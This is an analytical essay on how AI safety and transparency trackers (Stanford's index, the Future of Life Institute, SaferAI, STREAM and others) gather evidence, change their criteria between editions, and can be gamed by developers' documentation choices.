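The institute also revised its questions about outside testers to cover their independence. OpenAI answered that it had no financial ties to METR or to the American and British government institutes. It left Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular off that list, but included them in its list of testers with which it had no governance ties. Google DeepMind said it pays its testers but that the payments don't depend on their conclusions. A grader who wants to give more credit for unpaid reviews needs this information.

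Nobody outside the companies can check most of the answers. The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Z.ai, for example, ticked all five emergency measures on the survey's list, including a live drill in the past year and round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. The institute then listed "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" among the company's strengths, probably because of these answers. Z.ai has published no safety framework that readers could consult for more detail.

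The institute's staff don't always adopt a company's description of itself. Google DeepMind answered that it had fully implemented its safety framework, but on the grading sheet the institute listed the implementation as in progress, without giving a reason. Anthropic answered that it had substantially implemented its framework, and the institute repeated that answer.

A frank answer can also lower a company's grade. OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body if tests showed that a model posed an unacceptable risk. The institute wrote "No policy" on OpenAI's grading sheet and cited the survey. For xAI and Mistral, which did not answer, it wrote "No information found". An expert could reasonably mark OpenAI down more than the other two, even though they may have no policy either. The credit for answering the survey offsets this a little, but a company with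 several embarrassing answers might still do better by skipping those questions or the whole survey.

### Reports that companies write for Stanford

The Stanford team asks companies for much more than a survey response. For the first edition of its index, in 2023, the team itself gathered public information about each company. In 2024 it required companies to submit a report covering all 100 indicators, and 14 did. Wan and colleagues write that a company's report contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

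Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power and what hardware they used to train their main models. Others explained how they enforce their usage policies, or clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information earned about half their points. The average score rose from 37 to 58, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to these disclosures.

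Participation then fell in the 2025 edition, when only seven of the 23 companies the team contacted agreed to write a report: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team gave them four weeks, with up to two more on request. It wrote the reports itself for six others it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Stanford CRFM (2025) publishes all 13 reports on one page, so readers can compare what each company disclosed.

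Some of the new material could only have come from the companies. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, including $4 million for data processing, and Writer put the cost of its models at $7 million to $8 million. No other company gave a figure. Eight of the 13 companies now disclose how they protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Earlier research found that, of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would secure their weights, 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of the later disclosures.

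Companies sometimes also explain why they withhold information. Google acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the information for 30 of the 100 indicators, and it gave specific reasons for some of them. For example, it argued that exact computing power figures, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods. A rater would still give Google a zero for these indicators, but readers can judge its reasons.

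The seven companies that wrote their own reports scored about 54 points on average, and the other six about 25. Wan and colleagues think the main reason is that companies included information that the team could not have found, or not easily. But the gap doesn't measure how much a company gains by writing its own report, because the companies that did so differed from the rest in other ways.

Companies that wrote reports were probably more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues compared them with the other companies on six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as a change log, terms of use or downloadable model weights. The team could find these without a company's help, so writing a report should not affect the score. Yet companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of the six points on average, against 3.5 for the others, a gap of about 18 percentage points. The gap on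 the whole index was 29 points. Six indicators are too few to calculate how much of that larger gap comes from existing openness, but it could be a substantial part.

The groups are also small, and three companies account for much of the difference. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. All three sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. The other four companies that wrote their own reports averaged 36.5. Anthropic, whose report the Stanford team wrote, scored 46, higher than any of those four.

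Comparing the same companies over time doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and their scores fell by 5 and 37 points, respectively. Meta and OpenAI wrote reports in both years, and their scores fell by 29 and 14. The team had also rewritten most of the indicators by 2025, and Mistral had switched from a model with public weights to a closed one.

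Part of the gap could be information that the team missed. For the six companies that did not write reports, the team also had an AI agent search for evidence. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the human researchers had missed, and for an average of eight, the researchers found information that the agent had missed. Combining the findings must have closed some gaps. But the team could not know what both searches had missed, whereas a company writing its own report can ask the people who have the information.

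Refusing to contribute has different consequences for different companies. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Cohere declined to take part and got no score, while xAI wrote no report and got a public score of 14. Of the companies that declined, one said it was not an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency did not suit companies focused on business customers, although the three highest scorers all have that focus.

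A developer can disclose new information in its report to Stanford without adding it to the model's system card, in which case people who read only the card won't see it.

### Comments on draft scores

After two researchers had scored each company, the Stanford team sent all 13 companies their draft scores and the reasons for them. The 13 included companies that had not written reports, such as Anthropic and DeepSeek, which both responded. Companies had a week to send a first reply, and many then had long email exchanges and online meetings with the team.

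On average, a company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and its score rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. The final average was about 41, so these changes accounted for nearly a quarter of it. The two researchers had initially disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores, or about 11 per company. The companies' comments therefore changed the totals by about as much as the choice of researcher could have.

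Wan and colleagues don't separate the points companies gained by correcting scoring mistakes from those they gained by disclosing new information. This matters because a higher score could mean that a company made more information public, or only that the score now describes more accurately what was already public.

In their study of three system cards, Reed and colleagues also sent each company's safety team a summary of their judgment on every criterion, with reasons, and encouraged the team to raise concerns or disagreements. They say they considered the objections in good faith before settling the scores. The paper does not report how many objections the companies made or whether any score changed, and the detailed assessments are in separate files.

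Developers' comments should have less effect under STREAM's rules than under Stanford's. Suppose a grader drafts a score of zero because a card appears to omit the number of experts who took a test. If the company replies that the number is on page 92, the grader should correct the score under either set of rules. If the company instead replies that there were 36 experts, a grader applying STREAM should keep the zero because the number still isn't in the card, but the Stanford team could award a point once the company lets it publish the answer. Stanford's approach gets companies to disclose more, while STREAM's scores more accurately reflect the card the public had at release.

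The Future of Life Institute describes no stage at which companies comment on draft grades. This protects the panel from lobbying, but it also gives companies no regular chance to point out errors in the grading sheets before the experts use them.

Companies' comments are likely to push scores upward even if everyone is honest. A company has a strong reason to dispute a zero and none to mention an undeserved point. If graders make ten mistakes in a company's favour and ten against it, the company will tend to report only the second ten. Graders could reduce this bias by rechecking a sample of the points they awarded as carefully as the disputed zeros.

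Graders may also feel some pressure to be generous. The number of companies writing reports for Stanford halved in a year, so the team has a reason to stay on good terms with those that remain. Wan and colleagues write that the repeated contact increased trust. Trust makes companies more willing to share information, but it could also make graders reluctant to insist on a low score. The published results don't suggest that this happened much, since Meta and OpenAI both took part and scored below average. Publishing the draft scores next to the final ones, with a reason for each change, would let readers check whether it did.

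### Ties between graders and companies

SaferAI has the most direct tie to a company it grades. It helped write the safety framework of G42, which came third in SaferAI's ranking.

SaferAI's advice could have raised G42's score even if the raters were impartial. SaferAI's criteria reflect its own firm views about what a good framework contains, so a company that drafts its framework with SaferAI's advice is likely to include more of what the criteria reward. If the advice was good, the framework may be better, but the ranking then partly measures which companies received advice. The raters may also have read vague passages more generously because they knew what their colleagues had meant.

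The effect can't have been very large, because G42 still missed most of the available marks. Cautious readers can leave G42 out of the ranking without changing any other developer's score.

The Future of Life Institute says it chose its panel for "domain expertise and absence of conflicts of interest". It prints the members' biographies but doesn't define a conflict or publish a declaration from each member. The usual concern is financial, such as a consulting contract with one of the companies, but experts can also have strong commitments unrelated to money. One panel member, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and one indicator covers how companies have responded to proposed AI laws. Companies that oppose such laws might expect a tougher assessment from this panel than from one with different views, although Revanur's role doesn't make her a biased grader,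 and it would be hard to find an expert on AI policy without opinions about it.

Two of the institute's ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which the institute describes as its own statement. A company can therefore improve its standing by cooperating with the institute or supporting one of its campaigns. Experts can give these two indicators little or no weight, but readers can't tell whether they did.

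Stanford's disclosures are more specific. Wan and colleagues discuss possible conflicts of interest for each team member, using a deliberately broad definition. Team member Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025. They write that the team had settled all the scores by then, that he took no further part in the project, and that Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, independently reviewed his work. They also disclose that Bommasani helped write the EU's Code of Practice, which is relevant because the study compares companies that signed the code with those that did not.

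## When the criteria change between editions

A developer's score can fall from 60% in one edition to 50% in the next without the developer becoming less open, because the grader may have changed the criteria, the people who apply them or the evidence they read. An industry average also depends on which companies are included, so adding a few secretive ones will lower it even if the other companies' scores stay the same.

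### Stanford's fall from 58 to 41

The average score in Stanford's index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Wan and colleagues write in their abstract that the progress of the previous year "has deteriorated". Later in the paper they list several other possible causes of the drop, including changes to the indicators, the set of companies and how the information was gathered.

The companies are the easiest of these to separate. Nine of the 14 companies from 2024 returned in 2025, five did not, and the team scored four for the first time. The newcomers did badly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. This breakdown is recalculated from the published scores and does not appear in the paper:

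| Group | Average score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 | |
| The nine returning companies, 2024 scores | about 55 | about −3 |
| The same nine, 2025 scores | 49 | −5 to −6 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 41 | −8.5 |

(The second row is approximate because Stanford CRFM says only that AI21 Labs fell by less than 10 points.)

About two-thirds of the fall therefore comes from the change in which companies were scored. The five that left had scored above average, and the four that joined scored far below it. The companies scored in both years lost only 5 or 6 points on average.

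Even that smaller fall reflects changes in the rubric as well as in disclosure. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones. They also combined three earlier groups, on risks, limitations and trustworthiness, into one group of five indicators.

Many of the new requirements are stricter, but others are easier to meet. For example, a company now has to name only its five largest sources of each kind of training data, because the team had learned that companies usually didn't answer when asked for every source. Wan and colleagues don't estimate how much harder the new set is overall.

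Stricter indicators probably didn't cause most of the change, because they should have lowered all nine companies' scores by roughly similar amounts. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while Writer gained 16 and IBM 31. The gap between Meta and IBM grew from 4 points in 2024 to 64 a year later. A new rubric can suit one company better than another, but it would be surprising if that alone explained a gap this large.

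The best evidence of a real decline comes from comparing what the same company disclosed on the same subject in both years. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

- AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025 it gave no figure.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- Meta gave the type and number of chips it used in 2024, but only the type and the total hours in 2025.
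- Mistral's main model had public weights in 2024, and the one it chose for 2025 did not.

The first three are losses of information under any rubric. Mistral's case is a little different because the company changed both what it releases and what it writes about it. But these are selected examples, and Wan and colleagues don't report a score for the nine unchanged indicators, so the paper doesn't show how much of the 5 or 6 points they explain. A score based on nine indicators would also be crude, because each one would be worth 11 points.

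The raters are a less likely cause. Two team members gave the same score in 85.3% of cases in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025, so they had not become less consistent. The whole team could still have become stricter, which agreement rates would not show.

The editions would not have been comparable even if the criteria had stayed fixed. The team used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, but the average score rose by 21 points, largely because companies had begun writing their own reports.

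### The Future of Life Institute's four editions

The Future of Life Institute has changed its index more gradually:

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Experts on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 |

The indicator count for the first edition comes from United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*, and the count for the second comes from Stelling and colleagues. The remaining figures are the institute's own.

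Comparisons with the first two editions are the least reliable. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in the second edition. The Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* attributes this partly to OpenAI publishing its whistleblowing policy and sharing information for the index. That is plausible, but the institute had also dropped about a fifth of its indicators and changed the size of the panel. The second edition used SaferAI's grades for safety frameworks, whereas the institute's own panel graded them in July 2026.

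The criteria in the two latest editions are much more alike. The institute kept all 35 indicators from December 2025 and added two to the domain on current harms. One covers serious incidents involving a company's products and how the company responded. The other covers military use of the company's AI, including the policies and safeguards that govern that use. If an expert weighted the nine indicators in that domain equally, the two new ones would make up 22% of the domain grade and 3.7% of the overall grade.

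Anthropic's grade for current harms rose from C+ to B-, even though the panel criticized it for "questionable military engagements". OpenAI's rose from C- to C, and Meta's fell from D+ to D-. The new indicators' effect on these grades is unknown because each expert gives one letter for the whole domain, so nobody can remove those indicators and recalculate the grade. Stanford changed far more of its criteria, but it scores each one separately, so it could calculate a score for the indicators that stayed the same. The institute could get a similar result by asking its experts for two grades in any domain it expands, one with the new indicators and one without.

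The panel changed too. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman graded in December but not in July, and Robert Trager joined in July. The other six experts served on both panels. The institute could publish the average grade from those six for each edition, which would remove the effect of the panel change without revealing anyone's individual grades.

Readers can follow some real changes when the criteria stay the same. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy. In December the institute reported that Anthropic had shared more details and promised a public version. By July 2026 Anthropic was one of only two companies in the index with a published policy. Its governance grade rose from B- to B between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions.

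Anthropic's overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66, but its letter grade changed in all six domains, rising in four and falling in two. Risk assessment fell from B to C+. In summer 2025, the institute credited Anthropic with the only human-participant trials on biological risk. A year later, it found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship model it was grading. The criterion had stayed the same, but Anthropic had a new model, which may partly explain the lower grade.

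### How OpenAI went from C+ to C

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in December 2025 to C in July 2026, and the institute's scorecard marks the change with a downward arrow. The underlying score fell by 0.03 points, from 2.31 to 2.28, which took it below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C because the score was still above 2.0.

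A change of 0.03 could easily come from the panel. If five experts grade a domain and one gives OpenAI a C instead of the B it would previously have received, the domain average falls by 0.2. The overall score, which averages six domains, then falls by about 0.03.

The change in membership could have had the same effect. Suppose, for simplicity, that every expert graded every domain. If the two who left had given OpenAI an average of 2.40 in December and the six who stayed had given it 2.28, the panel's average would have been 2.31. If the six had then given the same grades in July and the new member had agreed with them, OpenAI would still have dropped to a C. The 2.40 and 2.28 are invented, but a difference of 0.12 between two groups of experts would be unremarkable.

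The letters also depend on the institute's apparent rule of rounding down. The last column shows what would happen if it used the nearest letter instead:

| Company | Change in score | Published grades | Grades rounded to the nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −0.01 | C+ to C+ | B- to B- |
| OpenAI | −0.03 | C+ to C | C+ to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | C to C | C to C |
| Alibaba Cloud | −0.11 | D- to D- | D to D |
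| Z.ai | −0.24 | D to D- | D to D |
| xAI | −0.52 | D to F | D+ to D- |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | D to F | D to D- |
| Meta | +0.22 | D to D+ | D to D+ |

Under this rule, OpenAI would have received a C+ both times. The Future of Life Institute itself seems to have had some trouble with this boundary, since its July 2026 report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the results table and as a C+ in the paragraph above it.

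Rounding to the nearest letter would not solve the problem, because it only moves the boundaries. Under that rule, a company that fell from 2.16 to 2.14 would lose its plus. Readers can judge whether a company has changed better from the numbers than from the letters, and a tracker that shows arrows between editions could omit them for changes smaller than its panel's usual disagreement. xAI and DeepSeek had the two largest falls in the table, each more than half a grade point, and both get a lower letter under either rounding rule.

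### SaferAI's and AI Lab Watch's new methods

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, and Time magazine covered them in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024). In the second round, in July 2025, Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both done better in the first round, and OpenAI moved past Google DeepMind into second place.

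Between the two editions, SaferAI replaced a scale from 0 to 5 with percentages on 65 criteria, and it stopped counting system cards and research papers as evidence. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both publish a lot of research, so the second change could lower their scores more than those of a company that publishes little. Their risk management frameworks may also have become weaker, but the two sets of scores can't show whether they did.

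Stelling and colleagues also used 65 criteria in the study they published later in 2025, and gave the same five companies 34%, 33%, 21%, 20% and 16%. No company's score changed by more than two points between the two studies. The method was much the same in both, though the weights may have differed slightly.

Stelling and colleagues hope their scores will serve as baselines for judging whether companies' practices improve or get worse as they revise their frameworks. That will work only if SaferAI keeps its criteria and its rule about evidence fixed, or shows how any changes affect the scores.

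AI Lab Watch made the most complete change. When Stein-Perlman launched the new scorecard in May 2025, he wrote that it replaced the old one and that he had redone the content "from scratch". He thought the new version was better, and it probably was, but his short announcement didn't explain how to convert an old score into a new one. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated the site on 15 September 2025, so both its criteria and its evidence are now fixed. If a company scores 17% there and has a C in the July 2026 index, the two results differ in year as well as in method.

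STREAM and the AI Transparency Atlas have no second edition to compare yet. STREAM's first version is numbered, which will make it easy for graders to state which version they used.

### Rescoring an old report

The most direct way to separate a change in the rubric from a change in the developer is to apply the new rubric to the old report. Suppose a tracker used ten yes-or-no criteria in 2025. For 2026 it keeps five of them, drops five and adds five harder ones. A developer publishes a system card each year, and the tracker checks both cards against all 15 criteria:

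| | Five criteria in both rubrics | Five dropped criteria | Five new criteria | Score, old rubric | Score, new rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 card | 3 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2026 card | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 50% |

If the tracker publishes each card's score under the rubric of its own year, readers will see a fall from 60% to 50%. Rescoring the 2025 card under the new rubric gives 40%. The change in the rubric therefore took away 20 points, and the developer's better card won back 10:

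- Effect of the new rubric: 40% − 60% = −20 points
- Effect of the new card: 50% − 40% = +10 points
- Total: −10 points

The developer had improved, and the published scores made it look worse.

The size of the improvement depends on which rubric the tracker uses. The developer gained 20 points under the old rubric but only 10 under the new one, because half of its improvement was on criteria that the tracker has since dropped. Both figures are positive, so the card improved under either rubric. If one had been negative, the tracker would have to report that the card had improved in some respects and got worse in others.

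Rescoring works best on documents that exist independently of the rubric, such as system cards and safety frameworks. A grader who has saved the old version can rescore it at any time. Stelling and colleagues already do something similar on a small scale by examining how scores changed when companies revised their frameworks and weakened a commitment. If a later version of STREAM covered controlled trials, a grader could rescore the Claude 4 card from 2025 and give Anthropic credit for the trial that STREAM's first version left out.

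Rescoring old reports under the new criteria works less well for Stanford's index. Companies wrote their 2024 reports in answer to 100 questions, none of which was about, for example, which agent protocols (standards that let AI agents work with other software) a model supports. A company that knew the answer but had no reason to include it would get an unfair zero. Rescoring nine companies on the 91 changed indicators would also take 819 decisions, each made by two people. The team could instead rescore only the 36 indicators it derived from old ones, since the 2024 reports should at least contain something relevant to them. That would take 324 decisions.

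Software makes rescoring much cheaper. At the Atlas's prices, 50 models would cost a few dollars. But the tracker would have to save the passages its search first returned, since the web will have changed, and run the same language models on both sets of documents. Otherwise the scores still wouldn't be comparable, because the raters would have changed.

Human raters can change as well. A tracker could check for this by mixing a few old reports in with the new ones and comparing the old reports' new scores with their scores from the previous edition. If the raters are now consistently stricter, the difference is a rough estimate of the correction needed.

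### A fixed core and a change log

A remedy that takes less work is to keep some criteria unchanged in every edition and publish a separate score for them. In the example above, the old card scores 60% and the new one 80% on the five criteria that appear in both rubrics, so readers could see the improvement without rescoring. But with only five criteria, each is worth 20 points, and a single disagreement between raters could cancel the gain. A set of 30 or 40 shared criteria would be much more reliable. The institute's 35 unchanged indicators would be enough if it published results for each one.

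The core should contain facts that will still matter in five years, such as which version of the model the developer tested, who did the testing and what result would have counted as dangerous. Criteria that every company meets add little, such as those for publishing terms of use and a change log for their models, which all 13 companies in Stanford's index met in 2025.

Trackers should also publish their own change logs. A useful log would list every criterion added, removed or reworded, with the reason, and any changes to the evidence, raters, weights and companies. Wan and colleagues come closest, with counts of the changes, a section on the reasons and a map from old indicators to new ones. They don't estimate the effect on scores, which most readers would want to know. Stelling and colleagues call for change logs from AI companies, for a reason that applies equally to graders. They write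 that without the logs, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework for good reasons or weakened it.

### Should trackers stop changing their criteria?

Keeping a rubric fixed would make it easy to compare editions, but the results would gradually become less useful. Wan and colleagues raised their standards because they had been giving points for statements that contained almost no information. Some subjects also become important after a grader has written the criteria. Stanford's 2023 indicators did not cover synthetic training data, and the institute's December 2025 edition had no indicator on military use. A tracker that never changed its criteria would continue to omit such subjects.

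On the other hand, frequent changes make it harder to hold companies to account. A company can blame the new criteria for a lower score and still take credit for a higher one. Readers also need stable criteria to notice when companies gradually retreat from their commitments. For example, the panel's complaint in July 2026 that companies had weakened their promises to pause development relied on a comparison with their earlier promises.

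Raising standards makes more sense for a tracker meant mainly to get companies to disclose more, because a rubric that most of them already satisfy gives them no reason to improve. Comparability matters more when regulators or investors use the scores to judge a trend. Most trackers are meant to serve both purposes, and they can if they make large changes every few years instead of small ones in every edition and score at least some companies under both rubrics in the year they switch. Scoring three of the nine returning companies on the old indicators in 2025 would have taken Stanford 300 more decisions, less than a quarter of the 1,300 it made anyway. Readers would then have had some idea of how much of Meta's 29-point fall came from changes in its disclosures rather than changes in the rubric.

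## How a score can rise without more disclosure

Even under a fixed rubric, a higher score doesn't always mean readers have more information. Developers can earn some points with a vague sentence, a better layout or a signature on a pledge. Published results show a few of these effects, but not whether developers intended them. Other effects follow from the scoring rules but would be hard for an outsider to notice.

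### Effects that published results show

The easiest way to earn a point is to mention a subject without giving any useful detail, if a vague sentence is enough to meet the criterion. Mamirov and colleagues read 100 Hugging Face model cards for the AI Transparency Atlas. About 65 mentioned safety evaluation and about 60 mentioned bias and fairness, but much of what they said was superficial. Most of these cards would still have earned the point on a yes-or-no item about either subject. Few of the developers can have had a grader in mind, so the superficial treatment was probably habit.

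A graded scale reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company's leadership shows that it takes risk seriously. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% for this, the same as Anthropic. They credited xAI's statement that it "seriously considers safety and security", along with its general warnings about misuse and loss of control. Meta, which wrote only that it would release models responsibly, got 10%. A company could therefore raise its score from 10% to 50% by adding a paragraph of similar statements, without committing to anything.

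A score can also rise when public information is copied into the fields that a grader checks. For some benchmarks, the Evaluation Cards system can fill its 28 documentation fields from a card that other software compiled from public papers and repositories. Reuel and colleagues report that, of the 118 benchmarks with GPT-5 results, the 64 with such a card scored 93% for completeness, or about 26 fields, and the rest scored 11%, or about three. The cards added no new information, though the benchmarks that had them may have been better documented to begin with.

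This repackaging can still help readers, who no longer have to search several websites for the same facts. STREAM's one-document rule is meant to give developers points for copying details into the system card. But a tracker should describe the improvement as better organization, not greater openness.

Five of the ten information-sharing indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index cover a company's participation in voluntary schemes: reporting to a G7 process, signing the EU's Code of Practice, keeping the Seoul commitments, answering the institute's survey and endorsing its statement on superintelligence. If the experts weighted all ten equally, these five would make up about 8% of the overall grade. The G7 reports and survey answers contain information, but a signature does not. It may still be a sign of openness, since Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the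 EU code scored above average on disclosure.

The institute's grades for safety frameworks are a clearer case. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no framework to grade, but the panel raised their scores slightly for signing safety commitments. One expert dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had promised in Seoul to publish a framework. If the panel counted that promise, it gave them credit for signing a commitment they had not kept.

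### Promises and Grok 4

SaferAI prefers "will" to "may", which gives companies a reason to make firm promises, including easy ones and ones they might not keep. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card despite committing to share results. SaferAI did not mark xAI down for this. On the criterion for telling the public about risks, xAI scored 75%, the same as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and higher than the other eight companies. That score had little effect on the ranking, because under the weights SaferAI used in July 2025 it contributed only about 0.3 points to xAI's total of 16%.

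The example shows that a promise can earn a company a higher score than its conduct deserves, but it doesn't show why xAI made the promise. xAI also changed its framework around the same time. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

SaferAI's method detects when companies weaken their written promises. In the August version, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards, so Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores on outside verification, auditing and escalation. Under this method, a company that keeps a firm promise in writing but ignores it scores higher than one that honestly weakens the wording.

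Firm promises may also be easier for some companies to make than for others. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. NVIDIA, for example, got 75% on emergency procedures for committing to regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers may have something to learn from these companies, or that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The frameworks alone don't show which explanation is right.

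### Effects that outsiders would struggle to see

If a grader gives a single score for each subject or document, one well-documented test can make up for several poorly documented ones. In the Atlas, cyber risk is one item worth 5 points. A thorough account of one hacking test could earn the label "detailed" even if the developer wrote nothing about three others.

Scoring every test separately, as STREAM requires, prevents this, but if the grader then averages the results, a developer can raise its score by leaving out a poorly documented test. In OpenAI's o3 card, the best-documented biology test at least partly satisfied 55% of the applicable criteria, and the long-form questions satisfied 36%. OpenAI published both, but if the card had contained only those two tests, deleting the second would have raised the average from about 46% to 55% while giving readers less information. A tracker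 that reports an average should also report how many tests it covers and whether any tests from the developer's previous card are missing.

Developers can also benefit from requirements that apply only in certain circumstances. For example, McCaslin and colleagues want a card to disclose how much refusals affected a test, such as by giving the number of questions the model refused to answer. If the card doesn't mention refusals, a rater can't tell whether the model refused no questions or a third of them, so the omission may not lower the developer's score, as McCaslin and colleagues admit.

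A developer can also raise its score by saying that a test mattered little. STREAM normally requires a developer to state which scores would indicate a dangerous ability, and why. If the developer says that the test contributed little to its safety assessment, it can earn full credit without giving any thresholds. This is sensible for minor tests, and readers learn that the test carried little weight. But a developer could also decide that a test was minor after seeing an alarming result. Registering each test's role with a third party beforehand would make that harder. McCaslin and colleagues already recommend registering thresholds this way.

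Scientific conferences face the same difficulty with their checklists. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) includes the instructions for a language model that helped authors check their answers before submitting to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The model had to accept "No" or "NA" if the author properly justified it, for example by explaining that calculating error bars would take too much computing power. It also had to look for discrepancies between the answer and the paper. But a rater grading a system card usually has no fuller record of the tests to compare it with.

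### The virology passage with higher marks

Several of these methods can work together in a few lines. Here is the invented passage about growing viruses again, after a developer has edited it for a better score:

> *Human baseline.* Twelve virologists with doctorates, whom we recruited through our professional networks, averaged 48% on 120 questions about practical problems in growing viruses. Individual scores varied. The model answered 61% correctly. *Elicitation.* The model had one attempt at each question and no internet access. *Limitations.* No test can capture every aspect of real-world risk, and we took this into account. *Conclusion.* We conclude that the model would not meaningfully help an untrained person make a biological weapon. We will keep our approach to testing under review.

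The figures are unchanged. The revision adds that the experts came from professional networks, that their scores varied and that no test is perfect, all of which a reader could have guessed. The last sentence now uses "will" instead of "may" but is a weaker commitment, because the original at least mentioned that the test might be repeated.

The scores below are illustrative, and the second row is a new item:

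| Method | Original | Edited, lenient rater | Edited, strict rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: does the developer report how people did? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes or no: does it discuss limitations? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| STREAM's three levels, for the description of the experts | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| SaferAI's seven levels, for the comparison with experts | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Letter grade for the conclusion | D | D | D |

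The lenient rater's reading is defensible. For full credit, STREAM requires a brief description of how the developer recruited its experts, and "through our professional networks" arguably qualifies. The strict rater wants to know which networks, and reads "discuss limitations" as requiring a limitation of this particular test. Clearer criteria would settle both disagreements.

The letter grade stays at D because the developer has added nothing to support its conclusion. Headings are less likely to influence an expert who grades the reasoning, though a tired expert might still grade a tidy document more generously.

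### Do developers write for the graders?

The best-documented link between a rubric and a developer's text is G42's safety framework, which SaferAI helped write. G42 got 90% for its risk committee, where no other company got more than 25%, and 90% for external audits, also the highest score. The framework does give specifics in both areas. It lists the four posts represented on the committee and commits G42 to an audit every year.

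The evidence that companies chase scores is stronger for tests of general ability. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which companies tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. They think similar problems could arise with safety tests in future. Developers pay attention to scores that customers see, and they may do the same with completeness scores if regulators or buyers start to rely on them.

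Mamirov and colleagues also warn that developers may try to maximize their scores instead of being more transparent. The Atlas dashboard shows developers their score for each subsection, so a company can see that child safety is worth 4 points and energy use only 1. Scoring a model costs less than six cents, so a developer could reword a page and rescore it until the label changed from "mentioned" to "detailed".

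The paper gives three reasons why raising a score without disclosing more should be difficult. The top label requires specific information, three language models vote on the quality of the text, and readers can compare a developer with its competitors and its own past. The first reason is sound if the models apply the label strictly, but xAI's score of about 80% raises some doubt that they do. The vote adds little protection because the same polished paragraph could mislead all three models. Comparisons with competitors help only while some competitors are not raising their scores the same way.

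### When writing to the rubric is a good thing

McCaslin and colleagues would welcome developers writing their system cards to satisfy STREAM, and they provide a template to help. Their first design goal was that only informative reporting should meet the standard, and they removed items whose value to outside readers was unclear. If a developer adds the number of test runs just to gain half a point, readers still learn how many times it ran the test.

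This reply holds when giving readers the information is the easiest way to earn the point, as with the number of questions in a test, which takes one line to state truthfully. It doesn't hold for "discusses limitations" or SaferAI's criterion on leadership, where a general sentence is easier to write than a useful one. Promises fall in between, because a firm promise to publish test results is easy to write but risky to make if a regulator can fine the company for breaking it, as under California's SB 53.

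The reply also assumes that the rubric covers most of what matters. A safety team with one week left before a release might spend it fully documenting five easy benchmarks instead of running a sixth test that could reveal a danger. The card's completeness score would rise, and every new statement in it could be true and useful.

Even points earned honestly can mislead people who misunderstand the score. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present high completeness as evidence that an evaluation was good, when it shows only that the documentation was full. A company could advertise that its tests were "93% complete", for example, and few customers would ask what the percentage measured. Reuel and colleagues explain the difference and give no grades, but they accept that they can't rule out the misunderstanding. A completed field may also contain accurate but minor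 details and omit more important ones.

### Defences and their costs

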